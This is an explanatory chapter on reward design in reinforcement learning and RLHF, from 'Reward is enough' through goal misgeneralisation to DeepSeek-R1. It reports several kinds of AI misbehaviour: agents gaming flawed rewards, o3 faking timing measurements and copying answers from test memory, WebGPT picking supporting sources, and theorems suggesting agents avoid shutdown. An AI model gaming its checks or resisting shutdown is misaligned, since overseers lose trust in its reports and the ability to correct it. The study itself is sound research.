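Nearly every agent described so far learned from a reward, a single number that its designers chose to stand for the goal. In May 2021, four DeepMind researchers argued that maximising such a number could produce every kind of intelligence. By December, other researchers had proved that some tasks have no suitable reward of the usual kind. Experiments had also shown that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

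### "Reward is enough" and the case for several numbers

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be explained as a means of maximising reward. On this view, an agent in a rich enough world needs perception, memory, language and social skills because they help it collect more reward. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn to persuade children to make less mess.

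Silver and colleagues expect the abilities to appear without any separate reward, which is a stronger claim than that a designer can train a skill by rewarding it. They also think that the choice of reward hardly matters. If an agent earned 1 point for each round pebble it collected, it might learn about tides, invent tools and eventually build a company that collects pebbles. Their main example is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for the results of its games and still learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems. They also conjecture that powerful agents could learn general intelligence by trial and error, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

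TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that the paper repeated it instead of giving specific evidence. The hypothesis is hard to test because one can describe almost any successful behaviour afterwards as maximising some reward. The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test, but the results since 2021 don't settle it. The most general systems of 2026 learned to predict human text before they trained on rewards, so they don't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

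Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted much of the argument but objected to the single number. Most real decisions involve several aims. Silver and colleagues had suggested adding these together with weights, but a weighted sum can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0 |
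| Footpath | 0 | 1 |
| Side streets | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the motorway scores w, the footpath 1 − w and the side streets 0.45. Either the motorway or the footpath always scores at least 0.5, so the robot never takes the side streets, even if every customer would prefer them. Tossing a coin between the motorway and the footpath gives better average speed and safety than the side streets, but every trip is then either unsafe or slow.

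Strict priorities cause a similar problem. A designer may want the robot to consider speed only when two routes are equally safe. With a short list of routes, a large enough weight on safety achieves this. But if speed and safety vary continuously, no single number can represent the rule.

Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the agent a separate reward for each aim. An agent that has learned the values of speed and safety separately can adjust at once when its owner's priorities change, and the owner can see how it traded one against the other. They concede that an agent with one reward might develop several internal drives, much as animals evolved hunger and thirst, but think it more practical to build these drives in.

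The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities an agent would develop while pursuing some reward, whereas the route example concerns whether the reward represents what people want. An agent could become highly intelligent while maximising a reward that does not, which is why Vamplew and colleagues found the pebble example alarming. It reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They acknowledge that separate rewards would not guarantee control over such a machine either, since it might deceive its overseers.

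### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The older "reward hypothesis" holds that a reward can represent any goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Two of them, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also co-wrote "Reward is enough". A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

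A simple case shows the difficulty. A machine alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it turns left or right. Its owner accepts "always left" and "always right" but no mixture, much as it is safe for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right. With a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of what it earns in room 1 and what it earns in room 2. With L for left, R for right, and the rooms in order, it follows that

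V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If the two acceptable policies are worth 10 each, the mixtures also average 10, so at least one mixture is as good as the acceptable policies. No choice of rewards can avoid this.

Abel and colleagues considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also found an efficient way to check any particular task in a known, finite environment. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

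V_π = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each requirement that one policy should beat another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming finds rewards that meet all the requirements or shows that none exist.

Abel and colleagues applied this test to random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed greatly from one another. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these results don't indicate how often a designer would run into the problem. For agents that have to work in many environments, a more important result is their proof that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but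 no single reward that works in all of them.

The two-room problem disappears if the state includes the machine's previous turn. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that turn and 0 for changing it. The first turn has nothing to repeat, so with γ = 0.9, "always left" and "always right" are each worth 9, and both mixtures are worth 0. *Reinforcement Learning papers at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) suggests adding history to the state like this, and warns against reading the theorem as proof that some tasks have no reward function at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also notes that the limit applies to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states.

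The theorem therefore shows that a reward may have to depend on what happened earlier. But remembering the last ten turns multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the agent has to learn what to do in all of them. Abel and colleagues concentrated on Markov rewards partly for this reason.

Several rewards together can do the same job without memory. In the two rooms, suppose the first reward is 1 for turning left in room 1 and −1 for turning left in room 2, and the second is the negative of the first. If the owner requires both long-run averages to be at least 0, only "always left" and "always right" qualify. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards characterises it. This supports Vamplew and colleagues' view that several numbers can express more than a single number can.

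### Power-seeking and being switched off

Even a reward that is easy to write down may give an agent reasons to do things nobody asked for. Some researchers had long argued that an intelligent agent would avoid being switched off whatever its goal, because it could achieve little afterwards. Others thought this attributed human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal theory of the question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they presented at NeurIPS in December 2021.

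Suppose an agent can end up in any of four final situations, and only one of them requires it to be switched off. If the situations have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, 6 of the 24 possible orders put the 10 on being switched off. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best policy keeps the agent on. With 1,000 final situations instead of four, the share is 99.9%. The agent needs no survival instinct for this to happen, because most of the situations that could have the highest reward require it to stay on.

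The general theorem covers more complicated environments but is weaker. It pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of outcomes with a rearranged version that favours the larger set, so "most" reward functions means at least half of the rearrangements of any given one. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even those unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score.

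Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best achievable value from state s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and only the long run matters, a state has a power of n/(n + 1) when the agent can reach and remain in any of n situations from it. Being switched off, which leaves only one situation, has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice of three has a power of 3/4.

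Seeking power is not always optimal, even under these definitions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move first to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the lower-power state is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, because the other move is a detour for most goals.

The theorems make the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe its state fully, and its policy is optimal. The results about shutdown also assume that only the long-run average reward matters. With γ = 0, for example, an agent gains nothing from keeping later options open. The count also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately and could reward an agent for switching off on request. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try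 to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

The assumption of optimality drew the most criticism. In an online discussion with Turner, one critic argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation, so its properties reveal little about trained agents. The critic added that agents may learn goals very different from the rewards they trained on. Turner replied that an agent that was capable but not optimal could also work out that most goals are easier to achieve while it is running. He later conceded that the critic had been right about optimal policies and that not listening had been a serious error. He still found the theorems interesting, but now thought they applied to the goals an agent uses in its own planning. He also came to think that the paper had been wrong to treat reward as what a trained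 agent tries to obtain.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumptions of optimality and full observation. Its results require only that changing something, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's choices from one outcome to others. Suppose an agent picks the best of the four final situations 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Averaged over all 24 possible rankings of those situations, it still ends up switched off in only a quarter of cases. But an agent that chooses at random is also switched off in a quarter of cases, so the proportion alone doesn't show how hard an agent would resist being switched off.

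The philosopher Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems do not establish the kind of power-seeking needed to support the claim that AI will disempower humanity. Keeping options open in a small decision problem is indeed very different from taking control away from people. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others. The theorems make it reasonable to expect that a capable planner with a long-term goal would often have some reason to avoid shutdown, but they don't show which goals real agents learn or how far those agents would go to achieve them.

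### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

Experiments had already begun to show which goals agents learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in May 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. The player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

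The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, 500 times as many levels as in the usual Procgen test, so they were unlikely to succeed by memorising them. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned the equivalent of "go down" in the column of cells.

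The agents were not completely indifferent to the coin. They missed it less often than a player who couldn't see it and could only run into it by accident.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and more such levels helped further. The original 100,000 levels had varied nearly everything except the coin's position, the one feature that could have distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

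Variation in a narrow range was less effective. In a maze game, a mouse trained to find cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner only partly fixed this, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so one can hardly call this choice a mistake without knowing what the designers intended. This is the same kind of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues had described, but about the goal rather than the rules of a new level.

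A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake, though they were only a means of opening chests. Collecting keys may be easier to learn than opening chests because it gives more frequent signs of progress.

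### What the agent was pursuing

The CoinRun agents' behavior fit two goals, running right and reaching the end wall. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept running in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. PPO also trains a value function. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, so someone who inspected only the value function would have misjudged where the agent was going.

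Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour: either it pursues some goal from a list, or it follows fixed responses to what it observes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new situation but the first explanation fits its behaviour better. In a small grid world, they simulated a policy that kept going to the target's old position. Its path was about 8 million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. For a policy that wandered at random after starting in an unfamiliar place, they estimated a 7% probability that the behaviour was goal-directed.

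The calculation requires a list of possible goals, so it is practical only in very small worlds. But it captures an important difference from the Atari failures in the previous section, where many agents stopped playing well. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use all its skills to bring about a bad result.

This also means that making an agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what will happen and one that estimates the reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the prediction model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

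### Attempts to separate the goal from its stand-ins

One remedy is to train on cases where the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour. But if such cases are rare, ordinary training may give them too little weight. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in only one level in 1,000. An agent that runs past the coin in those levels averages 9.99 points, while one that always finds it averages 10. The difference is so small that training may stop before the agent learns to look for the coin.

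*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different training objective, minimising the largest regret on any level, where regret is the best possible return minus the agent's own. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 10 on the rare level, however rare that level is, so this objective directs training towards it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

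In experiments with generated grid worlds, agents trained by ordinary domain randomisation learned the wrong goal. Methods that choose levels by regret, as PAIRED does, were more robust, though they didn't always find a policy that minimised the largest regret. The approach needs some levels that distinguish the two goals, and a correct reward on those levels. If every level a designer can generate has its coin at the right-hand end, a policy of running right has no regret on any of them.

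*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using feedback from a large language model, which could supply information missing from the training levels, such as that coins are usually valuable and walls are not. This would work only if the feedback matches what the designers want. The rebuilt Atari games of October 2026 make varied training easier, but someone still has to suspect that a feature might mislead the agent before varying it.

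### When the reward itself is wrong

In CoinRun, the agent scored badly on the reward it had trained on. With a misspecified reward, the agent instead scores well while doing the wrong thing, as in Irpan's boat race, where it didn't finish the course. More varied levels won't correct this, because the reward favours the wrong behaviour in training too.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, published in January 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how such failures depend on an agent's capability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each with a "true" reward used only to judge the results. Some flawed rewards gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road.

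The clearest example comes from the traffic simulation, where the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true aim is to keep the average journey time short, but the agent's reward is the average speed of the cars. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and letting one more join would leave all 21 travelling at 28. If that car instead stops on the slip road forever, the average speed of the 21 cars is 600/21, or about 28.6. The agent therefore earns more reward by leaving the car there, although its passengers never arrive.

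Small networks learned to merge with only a slight effect on the other traffic. Larger ones learned to stop the joining cars altogether, so the flawed reward rose and the true one fell sharply. With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of these cases it fell abruptly. These abrupt drops would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' results. In some of the environments, longer training, finer control or better observations also lowered the true reward.

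Greater capability sometimes helped even when the reward was flawed. In Riverraid, one such reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and so also scored more points under the game's own rules. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start while the game continued.

The diabetes example is more debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward by cost, for a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. A richer patient might prefer the larger network's treatment, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whose aims the designers write down.

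A flawed reward can also look sound in testing. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the flawed and true rewards tended to rise and fall together across episodes, even for agents that were exploiting the flaw. Only the motorway reward based on average speed was negatively correlated with the true reward. A designer who tested a flawed reward on an early agent could therefore find that it matched the true reward well and still be surprised by a stronger agent later.

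Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes without access to the true reward. They compared each new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flagged large differences. By chance, a detector would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 50% of the time. One detector did so 88.1% of the time in the epidemic simulation but only 57.1% of the time in one of the traffic tasks. Another reached 88.9% in a different traffic task but only 45.2% in the epidemic simulation. These figures are rough because each test involved at most 23 policies, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The size of a difference also doesn't show whether the new policy is better or worse than the trusted one.

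## December 2021: human judgement as the reward

People can usually tell which of two backflips or two summaries is better, even when they can't write a correct reward for the task. Researchers can train a network to predict these judgements and use its predictions as the reward. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) to train deep reinforcement learning agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Collecting 5,000 judgements took about five hours of work, which would cost about 36 dollars at the American minimum wage. In 2021, researchers reduced the number of judgements needed to train a simulated robot and applied the method to harder writing tasks, for which nobody could write a scoring formula.

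### From comparisons to a reward

A person sees two clips of a robot, or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. The reward model gives the two options scores r₁ and r₂, and predicts that the person will pick the first with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises a clip's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model assigns to its steps, so the model can learn a reward for every step from judgements of whole clips.

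Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores two answers at 3 and 2, and so predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they choose the second. Each update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, they become 3.27 and 1.73 if the person chooses the first answer, and the predicted chance of that choice rises to 82%. If the person chooses the second, the scores become 2.27 and 2.73, and the predicted chance of choosing the first falls to 39%.

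The formula treats people's inconsistencies as random noise. But people may also have systematic biases, and *B-Pref* (2021) notes that a reward model that ignores them can infer the wrong preferences. If judges tend to pick the longer of two summaries, for example, the model learns to reward length.

The reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. An agent that maximised its score alone would eventually find its errors. Developers of language models therefore usually maximise

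E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the new model's responses. DreamerV2 uses the same measure of mismatch for its codes. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, programs usually subtract the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

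The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r/β). Suppose a model can give a dull answer, a good answer or a string of gibberish. The reward model correctly scores the first two at 2 and 3, but wrongly gives the gibberish 5:

| Model | Dull answer | Good answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 10% | One in a billion |
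| β = 1 | 77% | 23% | Almost never |
| β = 0.2 | 6% | 94% | 0.02% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01% | 17% | 83% |

With a large β, the model hardly improves. With β = 0.2, it nearly always gives the good answer, and the reward model's mistake does almost no harm. With β = 0.1, gibberish becomes the most common response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a second reason for the penalty: it keeps the model from always producing the same kind of response.

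### PEBBLE: teaching a robot in an hour

Christiano and colleagues had used learning algorithms that discard old experience, partly because the reward changes whenever the reward model does. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses that experience by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. An off-policy actor-critic agent can then keep learning from its whole history.

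They also let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone judges it, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Without this stage, the first clips would show a robot twitching at random, and a person could hardly say which clip was better. Later, the program can select pairs of clips for which the predicted preference is close to 50%, since those answers are the most informative.

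To measure the results, Lee and colleagues replaced the person with a program that preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On three simulated walking tasks, 1,400 answers were enough for PEBBLE to match the same algorithm trained directly on that reward. The older method, which they rebuilt with PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks.

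Learning from a program whose judgements are always consistent is easier than learning from a person, so Lee and colleagues also judged clips themselves. They spent at most an hour per task, and each clip was one second long. With 50 judgements they taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and with 200 they taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. In another task, a two-legged robot trained on the standard reward had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 judgements, it walked on both legs. Only the researchers, who knew the method well, gave judgements in these tests, and the movements were easy to judge at a glance.

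### BASALT: Minecraft without a written reward

The MineRL BASALT contest used tasks that take longer to judge and are harder to define. Agents had to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build a pen for animals without disrupting a village, and build a village house. The organisers deliberately supplied no reward functions. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), entrants could use any feedback that people familiar with Minecraft could give after no more than 30 minutes of instruction.

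About 300 people registered, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Contractors watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better, and a rating system for players turned thousands of these choices into scores. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report these results, in which 0 is about the average entry:

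| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its results on the waterfall task, and its performance on the other tasks was close to that of plain behaviour cloning. The team combined hand-written rules, a navigation policy that copied human players, and a network trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images to recognise features such as caves and water. The obsidian team's agent learned only from recordings of players. It had a memory, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the task instead of wandering off.

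NotYourRL tried a reward model but had no time to collect human comparisons, so the team generated comparisons automatically. It always ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For example, a network can recognise an expert's clip without learning to judge whether an animal pen is well built.

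None of the three winning agents used a reward learned from comparisons. The best agents succeeded far less often than people even at finding caves, which the organisers had expected to be the easiest task. For the next contest, the organisers concentrated on fine-tuning foundation models, which have already learned from large amounts of data (*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, 2023).

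### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI was already training such models from comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had taught versions of its language model GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. Readers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The trained models had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain.

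It is easy to check a summary of a short post, but a person would have to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by dividing the work. Their model summarises short passages of the book, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until only one is left. If each round shortens the text by a factor of ten, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. At every level, a person only has to compare two short summaries with the text they summarise. Collecting the same judgements from people who had read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much.

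Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too late to have been in its training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

Dividing the book into passages caused some errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. The first round of summaries can also leave out a detail that seems trivial in chapter 2 but matters in chapter 30. A judge who sees only those summaries can't notice the omission, so more feedback of this kind would not correct the problem.

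The project also tested whether collecting comparisons is a better use of people's time than collecting demonstrations. With 5,000 to 10,000 examples, the two were about equally useful for summarising passages. Beyond that, additional comparisons helped considerably more than additional demonstrations, and people could produce comparisons three times as fast.

### WebGPT: answers with references

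*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The agent reads a text version of the current page and issues commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it has finished browsing, it writes an answer based on the passages it quoted. A judge can use the references to check the answer without doing separate research.

The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using this browser and 21,500 comparisons between the model's answers. The model first imitated the demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues then used the reward model either to train the agent with PPO or to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers it wrote. Judges preferred the PPO agent's answers to the imitating model's 58% of the time, and the best of 64 answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

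Picking the best answer needs no further training, but it takes 64 times as much computation per question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this method also benefits from visiting more websites, and that PPO may exploit the reward model's errors more.

The best system's answers beat those of the people who had provided the demonstrations in 56% of comparisons, and beat the most popular Reddit answers in 69%. A model trained only to imitate those people would not normally win more than 50% of comparisons with them. On questions designed to prompt answers that repeat common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true. But it told one questioner that thinking can make a wish come true, after quoting an unreliable source.

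This failure suggests a weakness in the training, which rewards answers whose references look convincing to judges. The model can therefore learn to select passages that support its answer and ignore those that don't. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this, as the model tended to accept the assumptions in questions. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

### InstructGPT

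Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same steps for nearly everything that OpenAI's customers asked of a language model, from brainstorming to rewriting text. About 40 contractors first wrote model responses, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. Ranking takes less reading per comparison than judging separate pairs, because four ranked responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the version that imitated the contractors.

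Training InstructGPT took 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, a tiny amount of text compared with what GPT-3 had been trained on. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When a task required the model to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't there in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

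The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements were in their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. A single judgement is therefore a noisy measure of quality, and the reward model can learn little more than the average taste of the people hired. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group rather than with human values in general. When helpfulness conflicted with truth and safety, the contractors put helpfulness first during training, but truth and safety first in the final evaluation.

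PPO also made the model worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in more training on ordinary text reversed much of this decline, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can score some tasks without predicting what people will prefer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run tests on code, or check every step of a formal proof. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on rewards of this kind. The researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that a language model could learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

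Their first model, R1-Zero, started from a network that had only learned to predict text. It wrote 16 solutions to each problem and received a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The learning rule compares each solution with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all have the right format, the correct ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Comparing the solutions with each other replaces the value network that PPO would need. If all 16 are correct or all wrong, every solution gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. As in XLand, the tasks therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

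R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human entrant. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. No one had shown it examples of this or directly rewarded it for doing so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

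For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added human-like examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used reward models for general requests, where no program can check the result. It used these only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. The preference data for the helpfulness reward model came from another language model's judgements, so "human preferences" may reach a model indirectly.

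### What one bit can teach

A pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and only 0.08 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its rewards for correctness therefore contained at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte, although a single solution could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

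So little information was enough because the network had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 2.8 million for every attempt it later made. If a correct solution needed just ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, an untrained network choosing at random would find it once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. A network that already solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

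Pre-training thus largely solves the exploration problem that agents faced in Montezuma's Revenge, because later training only has to identify which of the methods the language model has already learned will work. Developers can also pre-train a network once and use it for many tasks. The later training is still far less sample-efficient than human learning, since it uses 5.3 million practice attempts, far more than any mathematics student gets.

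### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. One way to compare these views is to let the model attempt each problem many times. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per attempt, users see a large improvement, even though the original model could already find the answer.

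DeepSeek's explanation partly supports this "sharpening" view. Its researchers say the base model had seen so much mathematics and code that it could produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. The WebGPT results also fit this view, because choosing among 64 answers from the model trained by imitation worked better than training that model with PPO.

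The case that training creates new abilities is stronger for long tasks. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the proof about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will complete the proof 13% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete a proof that it would not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts. DeepSeek's researchers also emphasise that checking and reconsidering became more common without any demonstrations. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is compatible with both views, because it measures single attempts.

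The reward partly determines how far such training can go. In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. If that trend continued, a gain of nine points would require 32 times as many comparisons, or about half a million instead of 16,000. Doubling the reward model's size added only about 0.4 points. Checkable rewards don't require human comparisons, and R1-Zero was still improving late in its training. Its accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, so the gains came from longer reasoning as well as more training.

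### Reward hacking in code

Tests are harder to exploit than a reward model, but they are still a proxy for what people want. If the tests for a squaring function check only that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9, a program that stores those two answers gets the same reward as one that squares its input.

METR, an institute that tests AI models, found behaviour like this in OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, the model tried to manipulate its score in about 1% to 2% of test cases. When asked to make a program faster, it replaced the functions that measured time, so the program only appeared fast. In another case, it found the correct answers in the testing software's memory and returned them instead of calculating its own.

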